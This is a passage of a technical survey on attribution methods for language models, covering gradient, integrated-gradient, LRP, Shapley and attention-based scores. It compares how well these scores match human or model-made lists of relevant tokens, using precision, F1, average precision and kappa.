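Another way to improve a list is to have a second group of people check it against stated criteria. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this in *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* for texts with a missing word that a model has to fill in, including simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Tony plants a 4-foot tree that grows 5 feet a year, and the model has to fill in how many years it takes to reach 29 feet.

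The annotators worked in up to three rounds:

1. An ordinary annotator sees the text and the correct answer, and marks all the tokens needed to reach it.
2. Senior annotators rate the marks for sufficiency from 1 to 3. A 1 means they couldn't reach the answer from the marked tokens alone, and a 3 means they definitely could.
3. They also rate compactness from 1 to 4. A 1 means the list has redundant tokens, and a 4 means it is very concise.
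4. If the average is below 3 for sufficiency or below 3.6 for compactness, the list goes back to an ordinary annotator for correction.

Shen and colleagues discarded any item that still failed after the third round. Since 3 is the highest rating for sufficiency, a list passed only if every senior annotator was sure the marked tokens were enough.

Several of the 2023 lists would fail. The list for the farm problem would fail on sufficiency, and the list for Jen's trip would lose points for compactness because it includes the unused "3".

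Lists that meet Shen and colleagues' criteria are much longer. Marked tokens make up 59.7% of the text on average in the English arithmetic items, whereas Wu and colleagues marked 5 of 24 words (21%) in the cookie problem and 3 of 30 (10%) in the farm problem. Part of the difference may come from the texts, since Shen and colleagues used only problems with at most two operations. But their criteria also require the words that connect the numbers, which the 2023 rule mostly leaves out.

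Discarding items that fail the strict threshold three times removes the questions for which people find it hardest to settle on a list. A model may therefore match the remaining lists better than it would match people's marks on questions in general. The ratings also test whether people can answer from the marked tokens, and a language model may not be able to do so even when people can.

### Lists made by language models

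Marking relevant words by hand is slow, so some researchers now have a language model do it. Mihaila used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, October 2024) to mark words in thousands of film reviews and in sentences with grammatical errors. Mihaila chose this model after comparing several models' marks with human marks on hate speech, then wrote seven versions of the instructions, guided by 30 hand-marked examples for each task, and kept the version that produced marks closest to the human ones.

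Two figures describe how close the model came. Precision is the share of the model's marked tokens that people had also marked, and recall is the share of the human-marked tokens that the model found. F1 combines them, and is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
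| Film reviews | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

In the film reviews, the model found about three quarters of the words people had marked, but 42% of its own marks fell on other words. It did better on grammar, where an error is usually in one identifiable place. These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat, since Mihaila measured them on the same kind of validation data used to choose the instructions. Newer models may well do better. For the training material, Mihaila also dropped every text the model had misclassified, because the marks would have justified the wrong answer.

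Mihaila reports agreement between human annotators as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle any number of annotators. Alpha was 0.84 for the film reviews, 0.64 for grammar and 0.46 for an existing collection of hate speech. Mihaila gives two different accounts of how the first two sets were annotated. According to the main text, two people marked the test sentences independently, but according to the appendix, they verified marks that the model had already made. *LIME-LLM* (2026) also describes verification of model-made marks, with the same numbers of examples and the same 0.64 for grammar. If both people started from the model's marks, they would tend to keep the same ones, so their agreement would be higher than if they had started from unmarked text.

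A model can also sort tokens by type instead of judging their relevance. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini sort every token in written solutions to GSM8K problems into one of six categories. One category holds numbers and symbols, and another holds words for arithmetic relations, such as "twice" and "remaining". Together, these two categories are close to Wu and colleagues' rule for word problems. The other four cover names and objects, pronouns and similar references, comments on the reasoning itself, and grammatical filler.

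When Singh and Hakkani-Tür ran the model again on 1,000 solutions, it gave the same label to more than 90% of the tokens on average, with a median of 92%. (They also report agreement above 97% for nine tenths of the solutions, which is impossible with that median.) These figures are not corrected for chance, and they measure only whether the model labels tokens consistently, so a model that always put "twice" in the wrong category would score just as well. To check whether the labels were right, they read through 20 solutions, about 6,000 tokens, and found no systematic problem, but they did not compare the labels with independent human ones. The categories also don't separate the numbers that matter from those that don't, so the "3" in Jen's trip would count as a number like any other.

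## How a model's use of each token is scored

Wu and colleagues took the formulas for their four gradient scores from *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* by Yin and Neubig (2022). Two of the scores measure how a token influenced the model's answer, and the other two measure how it influenced the model's preference for that answer over an alternative. Other methods score tokens by deleting them, tracing the answer's score back through the model, or learning from the model's attention weights.

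### The L1 norm of the gradient

A language model represents each token $i$ as a long list of numbers, its embedding $x_i = (x_{i1}, \dots, x_{id})$. Let $f(y \mid x)$ be the score the model gives to $y$ as the next token, before it converts scores into probabilities. In the cookie problem, $y$ is "20". In a CommonsenseQA question, $y$ is the letter of the option the model chose, so the saliency scores explain why it wrote "C", for example, and not why it wrote "bakery".

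If $x_{ik}$ rises by a tiny amount, $f$ changes by that amount times the derivative $\partial f / \partial x_{ik}$. The derivatives for all $d$ numbers in the embedding form the token's gradient, $g_i$. To get a single score for the token, the L1 norm adds up their sizes and ignores their signs:

$$S_{\text{GN}}(i) = \|g_i\|_1 = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \left| \frac{\partial f(y \mid x)}{\partial x_{ik}} \right|$$

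Calculating the scores takes little computation, because running the model once (a forward pass) and working back from $f$ to the input once (a backward pass) gives the gradients for all the tokens. The score measures how sensitive the answer is to a token, but not whether the token made the answer more or less likely.

### Gradient times input

The second method multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

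$$S_{\text{GI}}(i) = g_i \cdot x_i = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\partial f(y \mid x)}{\partial x_{ik}} \, x_{ik}$$

This estimates how much $f$ would fall if the whole embedding shrank to zero. The estimate would be exact if $f$ changed at a constant rate as the embedding shrank, but in a real model the rate changes, so the estimate can be far off.

Suppose a token's embedding has two numbers, (0.5, −2), and its gradient is (3, 1). The L1 norm of the gradient is 3 + 1 = 4, so the token appears to matter. Gradient times input is 3 × 0.5 + 1 × (−2) = −0.5, so the token appears to have slightly lowered the answer's score. The two methods can therefore rank tokens differently even when they use the same gradients.

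### Contrastive scores

Yin and Neubig's main example is "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would also fit. To explain why the model predicted "barking", Yin and Neubig compare it with a specific alternative, called the foil. "Dog" scores high when the foil is "crying", and "stop" scores high when the foil is "walking".

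The contrastive scores replace $f(y \mid x)$ with the difference between the scores of the answer $y$ and the foil $y'$:

$$g_i^* = \nabla_{x_i} \bigl( f(y \mid x) - f(y' \mid x) \bigr)$$

$$S_{\text{GN}}^*(i) = \|g_i^*\|_1 \qquad S_{\text{GI}}^*(i) = g_i^* \cdot x_i$$

In the two-number example, suppose the gradient for the foil is (3, −1). The contrastive gradient is (3, 1) − (3, −1) = (0, 2). The first number in the embedding raises both candidates equally, so it drops out. The contrastive L1 norm is 2. Contrastive gradient times input is 2 × (−2) = −4, so the token clearly favours the foil.

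Yin and Neubig tested the scores on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which are also the two smaller models in the 2023 study. They used sentences where a grammatical rule determines which earlier word matters. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" requires "themselves". Overall, the contrastive scores identified these words better than the ordinary scores, which did not always outperform random numbers.

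For film reviews and coin flips, Wu and colleagues used the opposite answer as the foil, such as "negative" for "positive". For GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, they used the correct answer, so contrastive scores exist only for questions the model got wrong. GPT-J got nearly all the GSM8K word problems wrong, but only 31 of the 50 CommonsenseQA questions when it wrote out its reasoning. The ordinary and contrastive averages for CommonsenseQA therefore come from different sets of questions.

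This rule would hardly work with current models, because a model that solves 97% of GSM8K would leave only one or two contrastive cases in a sample of 50. A researcher could instead compare the correct answer with a plausible mistake, such as 15 (Cody's share alone) in the cookie problem. The rule also fails if the right and wrong answers start with the same token, as 88 and 88,000 do, because the scores cover only the first token and the difference is therefore zero for the whole input.

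The choice of foil affects the result, though perhaps not drastically. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied errors by small open models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. They tried three more foils for each of 12 errors, and on average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that contributed most to the error stayed the same.

### Two functions with known answers

Simple functions show what the scores measure, because anyone can work out what each input contributes. In the first, each input is a single number:

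$$f = x_1 x_2 + 0.1\,x_3 \quad \text{at } (2, 3, 10)$$

For the function $x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$ at (2, 3, 10), the value is 6 + 1 = 7 and the gradient is $(x_2, x_1, 0.1)$, or (3, 2, 0.1). The gradient scores the first input above the second, although both are equally necessary to their product. The third input's score is only a thirtieth of the first's, although the third input contributes 1 of the 7.

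Gradient times input gives (6, 6, 1). Setting each input to zero in turn lowers $f$ by the same amounts, because $f$ changes at a constant rate in each input when the others stay fixed. But the three scores add up to 13, not 7, because the full product is counted once for each factor.

The second function has a ceiling of 1:

$$f = \min(x_1 + x_2,\; 1) \quad \text{at } (1, 1)$$

The inputs add up to 2, so $f$ is 1. Raising either input or lowering it slightly doesn't change $f$, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero. Removing one input doesn't change $f$ either, because the other is enough to reach the ceiling, but removing both lowers $f$ to 0. The same can happen when a word problem states a fact twice, such as "a dozen eggs" and later "the 12 eggs". A model's answer could depend completely on the number of eggs, and both mentions could still score zero.

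### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, avoids this problem by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. It starts from a baseline input $x'$, often all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real input. It then averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}(i) = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

In the function with the ceiling, the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Each derivative is 1 until the inputs add up to 1, halfway along the path, and 0 after that. The average is 0.5, so each input scores 0.5. In the first function, the scores are 3, 3 and 1. With this method, the scores always add up to the total change in $f$ between the baseline and the real input.

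The method requires one forward and one backward pass for each point on the path. Huang and Chan (2026) used 16 points in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. The main weakness is that intermediate points on the path, such as an embedding halfway between zero and "three", correspond to no word, so part of the score comes from the model's response to inputs that did not occur in training. The scores also depend on the baseline.

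### Deleting tokens

Leave-one-out deletion measures the change directly. It removes token $i$, runs the model again and records the difference:

$$\text{LOO}(i) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Deletion takes one extra run per token, or 24 runs for the words of the cookie problem. Like the gradient, it can miss a token's contribution when a text repeats itself, as the function with the ceiling shows. Deleting a word can also leave ungrammatical text, such as "eats times as many cookies".

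*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) averages the response's probability over every token that could appear in a position, instead of deleting the token there. It weights each possible token by its probability under the model, given the rest of the prompt. To get the score, it divides the response's probability with the actual token by this average and takes the logarithm. For "three" in the cookie problem, the average would include "two" and "four", which keep the sentence intact. Calculating the score exactly requires the response's probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position.

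Another option is to train the model to handle missing tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this with Steerling-8B. That model learned by filling in masked tokens, so replacing a word with a mask does not create an unusual input. But this doesn't help with models that already exist.

### Shapley values

Shapley values handle repeated information by removing tokens in combination. The method adds the tokens to an empty input one at a time and records how much $f$ changes when token $i$ joins. The token's score is the average change over all $n!$ possible orders, where $B$ is the set of tokens already present:

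$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \bigl[ f(B \cup \{i\}) - f(B) \bigr]$$

In the function with the ceiling, whichever input joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.5. In the first function, $x_1$ adds 6 if $x_2$ is already there and nothing if it isn't, so it scores 3.

Computing the values exactly takes a lot of computation because the 24 words of the cookie problem have $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, possible subsets. In practice, researchers estimate the values from a sample of them, which adds random error. Most of the subsets are also fragments that no one would write.

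### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the answer's score and divides it among the numbers in the layer below, then among those in the next layer down, until it reaches the input. In its basic form, the shares in every layer add up to the answer's score, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. Where a layer adds up weighted inputs, each input gets a share in proportion to what it contributed:

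$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj} + \varepsilon_j}\, R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the share of number $j$ in the layer above, $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects $i$ to $j$, and $\varepsilon_j$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Language models also multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, mainly when they combine attention weights with the contents of tokens. AttnLRP, a 2024 version, splits the product's share equally between the two factors. It needs only one forward and one backward pass.

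The main weakness is that the scores can depend on how the software carries out a calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$, which equals 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. The inputs score 6, 6 and 12 if the software calculates $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it calculates $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$. Either way, the function and its result are the same, and leave-one-out gives each input a score of 24.

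An older version, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and passes the whole share to the tokens' contents. Which version does better depends on the test. On film reviews with BERT, You et al. found that CP-LRP matched leave-one-out scores better than AttnLRP did, but AttnLRP had done better in earlier tests that removed or added tokens in order of their scores.

The table gives each method's scores for the two functions and its cost for a text of $n$ tokens.

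| Method | $x_1 x_2 + 0.1x_3$ | $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, 2, 0.1 | 0, 0 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Gradient times input | 6, 6, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 3, 3, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per point |
| Leave-one-out | 6, 6, 1 | 0, 0 | $n + 1$ forward passes |
| Shapley values | 3, 3, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | up to $2^n$ forward passes |
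| LRP | 3, 3, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |

Integrated gradients, Shapley values and LRP agree here only because the functions are simple. They can differ widely in a model with billions of parameters.

### Learning from attention weights

Attention weights cost almost nothing to obtain, because the model calculates them anyway. But each layer has many sets of them, called attention heads, and only some heads reveal which tokens influenced the output. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn how much to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, scores a token as a weighted sum:

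$$S_{\text{AT2}}(i) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i)$$

Here $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ places on token $i$ while the model writes the output, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned weight of that head. To find the weights, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 texts, made 32 versions of each with about half the tokens hidden at random, and recorded how the output's probability changed. They then chose the weights that best predicted these changes.

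Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes and must be repeated for every model. After that, scoring a new text takes less than half as long as a forward pass. AT2's main weakness is that it adds up separate contributions, so it cannot represent two tokens that matter only together or that can replace each other.

### Testing scores by removing tokens

Comprehensiveness can also test an attribution method, if the researcher removes the highest-scoring tokens instead of the ones people marked. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a version based on log-probabilities, where $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the output and $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring parts of the input:

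$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \setminus T_k)$$

They used $k = 5$. In a second test, they removed random sets of tokens and checked whether the scores of the remaining tokens predicted how likely the output would be. AT2 did better than the L1 norm and a simple average of all attention weights on three open models with up to eight billion parameters. It roughly matched a method that needs at least 32 forward passes for each new text. But AT2 learned to predict the effects of removing tokens, and both tests measure those effects, so the comparison favours it.

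Such tests can also favor methods that give high scores to every token. Huang and Chan found this with a common version that removes tokens at random instead of cutting the top few. It keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, so higher scores leave more of the text in place. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18, and the random scores did better on sufficiency (0.132 against 0.089).

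Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling the scores so that every method kept the same share of the text. They then compared eight methods with random scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. No method was clearly best on sufficiency, and the methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text. This may be because the models need much of the context to do the task, or because the methods rank the top tokens wrongly.

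On comprehensiveness, plain gradient scores and gradient times input did slightly worse than random scores on one of the two models (0.490 and 0.493, against 0.499) and better than random on the other. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average on both models. On one model, though, its lead came entirely from a set of yes/no questions, and several other methods did better on the remaining four sets.

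How well these methods work also depends on the type of text. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that gradient and attention methods did much worse on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that integrated gradients did well on hate speech by finding explicit slurs, but missed words that mattered in context. Word problems such as the one about the farm are probably closer to these harder cases.

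Both of these works introduce a new method and find that it does well. So does *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), which scores each token by tracing its influence through the written reasoning. Results from researchers testing methods they did not invent are therefore especially useful.

### Testing scores against known relevant text

A researcher can avoid judging scores by removal if they know in advance which text matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a made-up password in a long, unrelated text and asked the model for it. Only the instructions, the sentence with the password and the question should influence the answer. They measured how much of the total score each method gave to these parts. The results for Mistral-7B were:

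| Method | Text of 1,000 tokens | Text of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient times input | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| Shapley values (estimated) | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| ABO | 45.3% | 15.4% |

Zhang and colleagues developed ABO (attention bias optimisation), which adjusts how much attention the model gives each token to find the smallest changes that make the answer more likely. The size of each change is the token's score. Among the existing methods, AT2 did best in most of the settings, which is stronger evidence for it than its inventors' tests.

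Even the best methods gave most of the total score to irrelevant text, especially sentence breaks and common words such as "the" and "of". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods become less reliable as texts get longer. But the relevant tokens' share of the total also falls because longer texts contain more irrelevant tokens. The figures in the table imply that an average relevant token had about 3.3 times the AT2 score of an average irrelevant one in the shorter text, and about 8 times in the longer text. The relevant tokens stood out more in the longer text, but the small scores of thousands of irrelevant tokens added up to more. For the gradient norm, the ratio was only about 1.5 in both texts.

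They also used the scores to shorten long documents before a model answered questions about them. With half the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B answered 79.6% of the questions correctly using the gradient norm and 81.7% using ABO. With 95% removed, the figures were 10.1% and 51.2%, and AT2 reached 36.2%. The gradient norm is therefore good enough for discarding obviously useless text but poor at finding the few tokens that matter most, which is necessary for listing the four or five relevant tokens in a word problem.

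It is also much easier to check which tokens a model used when it finds a password than when it solves a word problem, where no one knows for certain. Zhang and colleagues came closest to checking this for word problems, using 50 GSM8K problems that a model had got wrong by misreading or overlooking a word. In one, 20% of 20 dance students take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The model took 25% of all 20 students, so it answered that 55% take hip-hop instead of 60%. When the researchers increased its attention to "remaining", it answered correctly. They chose the words by hand and corrected 45 of the 50 answers this way. They did not report the effect of increasing attention to other words, so some of the corrections may not depend on the word they chose.

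### Disagreement on the same input

Tan and colleagues show how much the methods' scores can differ on a single prompt. They asked a model for a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, without any commas. The model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. When used to explain why the model wrote a comma instead of "and", the gradient method gave the highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". AttnLRP and CP-LRP gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas".

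The LRP scores look more sensible, but that only makes them more plausible. Tan and colleagues got better evidence from a test on 60 errors. They masked the highest-scoring tokens one by one until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the gradient, which failed completely in two cases. Tan and colleagues did not test AT2 or ABO, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AttnLRP, so these studies do not show which of the newer methods is best.

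Even AttnLRP left many errors in mathematics unexplained. In one, Qwen3-0.6B had to continue "$(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$" and wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The model had all the numbers it needed but calculated the power incorrectly. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining such an error may require tracing the calculation through individual neurons, because scores for the input tokens do not show what the model computed from those tokens.

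## Measuring agreement between the list and the scores

Researchers use several measures of how well a relevant-token list matches the tokens' saliency scores. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same scores.

### One example, five measures

Suppose a question has 11 tokens, four of them on the list. A researcher scores the tokens under two different prompts:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
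|---|---|---|
| Four listed tokens | 2.0 each | 1.0 each |
| Seven unlisted tokens | one at 6.0, six at 1.0 | three at 1.2, four at 0.1 |
| Total | 20 | 8 |

The simplest measure is the mean absolute score of the listed tokens. If $R$ is the list and $S(i)$ is the score of token $i$, then

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{i \in R} |S(i)|$$

Gradient times input can produce negative scores, and taking absolute values stops these from cancelling out positive ones. In the example, the mean falls from 2.0 to 1.0, which suggests that the model relies less on the listed tokens under the second prompt.

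But the other tokens' scores add up to less as well. The share of the total score takes this into account:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |S(i)|}{\sum_{i} |S(i)|}$$

The listed tokens account for 8 of the total score of 20 under the first prompt (40%) and 4 of 8 under the second (50%), so measured by share, the model relies on them more under the second prompt. The mean measures how strongly the listed tokens affect the answer, while the share measures how much of the total effect comes from them. Wu and colleagues used the mean, although they wanted to know whether written reasoning makes a model "focus" more on important words, which is closer to what the share measures.

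Other measures use only the ranking of the tokens. Precision at $k$ is the proportion of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, $T_k$, that are on the list:

$$P@k = \frac{|T_k \cap R|}{k}$$

With $k = 4$, precision is 0.75 under the first prompt, because the unlisted token with a score of 6.0 takes one of the four places. Under the second prompt it is 0.25, because three unlisted tokens outrank the listed ones. Precision is higher under the first prompt even though its share was lower, because a very high score makes up a large part of the total but takes only one place in the ranking.

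For a selection $T$, token-level F1, which combines precision and recall, can be written as

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|T \cap R|}{|T| + |R|}$$

If the researcher selects the top five tokens, F1 is 8/9 (0.89) under the first prompt and 4/9 (0.44) under the second. If the researcher selects as many tokens as the list contains, F1 equals precision at $k$.

The area under the precision-recall curve avoids choosing $k$. The researcher lowers a threshold through all the scores and calculates precision $p_n$ and recall $r_n$ at each step $n$. A common way to calculate the area is average precision:

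$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (r_n - r_{n-1})\, p_n$$

Under the first prompt, the selection includes all four listed tokens once the threshold reaches 2.0. It then has five tokens, so average precision is 4/5, or 0.80. Under the second prompt, the selection has seven tokens when it first includes all four listed tokens, so average precision is 4/7, or 0.57.

Some researchers use the area under a different curve, the ROC curve. This area equals the probability that a random listed token outscores a random unlisted one. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) warns that it can look too good when people have marked only a small part of the text. For example, if 40 unlisted tokens outscore all four listed tokens in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the ROC area is 0.96, but average precision is below 0.1.

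### Baselines

These figures mean little without a comparison, so the last column below gives the average result of replacing the four listed tokens with four random ones or, for the three ranking measures, of putting the tokens in random order.

| Measure | First prompt | Second prompt | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.8, then 0.7 |
| Share of total | 40% | 50% | 36% |
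| Precision at 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| F1, top five | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Average precision | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Because 36% of the tokens are on the list, the 40% share is barely above chance, and a precision of 0.25 is below it. Chance average precision is higher, at 0.49, because in a short text a listed token often ranks near the top by luck.

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, chose Cohen's kappa over F1 because F1 does not correct for chance and tends to be higher when people mark close to half of the text. If the researcher selects as many tokens as the list contains, and $q$ is the proportion of all tokens that are on the list, kappa is

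$$\kappa = \frac{P@k - q}{1 - q}$$

This gives 0.61 for the first prompt and −0.18 for the second.

Random tokens are an easy baseline to beat in word problems, because most of the listed tokens are numbers. In the problems about Jen's trip and the cherries, three of the four listed tokens are numbers, so a rule that marks every number and nothing else has an F1 of 0.86 on each without understanding either problem. To find evidence that a model does more than respond to numbers in general, a researcher could check whether the relevant numbers score higher than the irrelevant ones.

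*SafeMath* (2026) compares mathematical models before and after a change meant to make them respond safely to word problems with harmful content. Attribution scores for numbers rose after the change. *SafeMath* interprets this as a stronger focus on numbers, which helps explain the models' better problem-solving. But the rise supports that interpretation only if the scores of other words did not rise in the same proportion. Even then, it would not show that the models focused on the right numbers.

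A token's position in the text also affects its score. In a film-review example that Wu and colleagues plotted, the tokens just before the answer had the strongest scores when the model answered without written reasoning. Special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, often get very high scores too, because models tend to attend to them heavily whatever the text is about. Tan and colleagues therefore exclude special tokens when they put scores on a common scale.

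Leaving out a single token can reverse a result. If the score of 6.0 in the example belongs to a start marker, excluding it raises the share under the first prompt from 40% to 57% (8 of 14). The share then falls to 50% under the second prompt, whereas it rises to 50% when the marker is included. A researcher using the share therefore has to report which tokens the total includes. Researchers can allow for position by comparing the listed tokens with unlisted ones at a similar distance from the answer.

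Agreement between two people shows how high a score we can reasonably expect. For the CommonsenseQA highlights, DeYoung and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.65 between the original workers' marks and their own. An attribution method that reached 0.65 would match the workers about as well as another person does. A much higher score might mean the method had picked up the habits of particular workers.

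### ERASER results on CommonsenseQA

DeYoung and colleagues published the best-known agreement figures for commonsense questions in 2019. They compared crowdworkers' highlights on CommonsenseQA with word scores from a BERT-based model that answered 48.7% of the five-option questions correctly. They computed the scores using attention weights, gradients, and LIME, which runs a model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simpler model to the results. As a baseline, they averaged ten runs with random scores.

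| Scores | Area under the precision-recall curve | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.606 | 0.080 |
| Gradient | 0.585 | 0.124 |
| LIME | 0.544 | 0.223 |
| Random | 0.594 | 0.072 |

Only attention matched the words people marked better than random scores did, and by just 0.012. LIME matched them least, but removing its top-scoring words lowered the model's confidence the most. A researcher who chose a method by how well it matched the marked words would have picked attention, which was little better than random at finding the words the model relied on.

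The random score is suspiciously high. Workers highlighted about 27% of the text, which averages 28 tokens, so random scores should reach only about 0.35. DeYoung and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have left the answer options out of the calculation, which would make the highlighted words a much larger part of the text. Whatever the cause, 0.606 doesn't look like good agreement next to the random score.

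Some of the tested models first select words and then answer from those words alone. One of them, trained to reproduce the workers' highlights, reached a token-level F1 of 0.52 but answered only 34.4% of the questions correctly. Another answered more questions correctly, 47.7%, but matched the highlights less closely. Its F1 was 0.33, lower than the score of about 0.43 that marking every word would give.

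The ERASER measures are still in use. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing attribution methods, includes token-level F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. It also includes ERASER's more lenient version of F1, which counts a selection as a match if it overlaps a human rationale by more than half.

### Attribution and models' own selections

Researchers can also ask an instruction-following language model which words mattered. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared the words models select this way with attribution scores on three classification tasks. In e-SNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In FEVER, it checks a claim against evidence, and in MedicalBios, it identifies a person's medical profession from a biography.

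They tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning (further training on the task), as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. For each text, they took as many top-scoring words as people had marked and asked the models to name the same number. They could calculate attribution scores only for the open models. The table gives some of the F1 scores, as percentages:

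| Words chosen by | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, gradient times input | 44.6 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 49.2 | 36.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its own selection | 43.1 | 28.8 | 60.0 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 30.0 | 32.6 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, its own selection | 52.5 | 43.2 | 60.8 |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attribution usually agrees with people better than models' own selections do, especially after fine-tuning. An attribution method had the highest agreement in five of the nine combinations of open model and task before fine-tuning, and in seven afterwards. However, GPT-4 Turbo's own selections agreed with people best on all three tasks, so the conclusion may not apply to stronger models.

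Some of the results look different when compared with chance. On FEVER, a score of 36.3 is only 2.4 points above chance, and Llama-3's own selections scored below chance. On MedicalBios, a score of 46.7 is more than twice chance.

Agreement also depended on whether the model could do the task. Before fine-tuning, the open models got 31% to 38% of the e-SNLI items right, which is close to guessing among three labels. Over ten rounds of training, agreement for gradient times input correlated with accuracy on FEVER (0.70 to 0.97 for the three models). The models' own selections showed no consistent pattern.

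Fayyaz and colleagues then masked the chosen words to see how often the model changed its answer. Before fine-tuning, masking the entire input changed fewer than 2% of Mistral's and Llama-2's answers on e-SNLI and FEVER, because these models gave nearly the same label to everything. No choice of words could have done well in that test. After fine-tuning, the results for Llama-3 on e-SNLI were:

| Words masked | Answers changed |
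|---|---|
| Llama-3's own selection | 22% |
| Random words | 28% |
| Top words by gradient times input | 46% |
| Words marked by people | 51% |

The words Llama-3 named had less effect than random ones. This may be partly because models sometimes named too few words, or words that were not in the text. The human-marked words had the largest effect, although people had chosen them without reference to the model.

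Brandl and Eberle found the opposite order of agreement when they compared layer-wise relevance propagation with four models' own selections. On English film reviews, kappa between people and the models' selections was 0.32 to 0.35 for Mixtral and 0.53 to 0.60 for the other three models. Kappa between people and the attribution scores was mostly near zero. The two studies used different attribution methods and texts, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Brandl and Eberle also found that the highest-scoring tokens were often in the task instructions, which people had not been asked to mark.

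Their study also shows that agreement depends heavily on the number of words selected. Without a limit, the models selected about 80% of the words in a film review, whereas people had marked about 30%. Brandl and Eberle then set a maximum for the models based on the human marks, so part of the agreement they report comes from that limit.

### How far these results apply to reasoning questions

In classification, the words that justify an answer are usually in the text. One e-SNLI item says that five children are playing and then that ten are. People marked "five" and "ten", which are enough to show the contradiction. The answer to a word problem has to be calculated, so high scores on the right words are weaker evidence that the model used them correctly.

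The classification models also output a single label, such as "contradiction", right after reading the text. Low agreement is harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning first, because a score for the question's direct influence on the answer can leave out influence that passes through the written steps.

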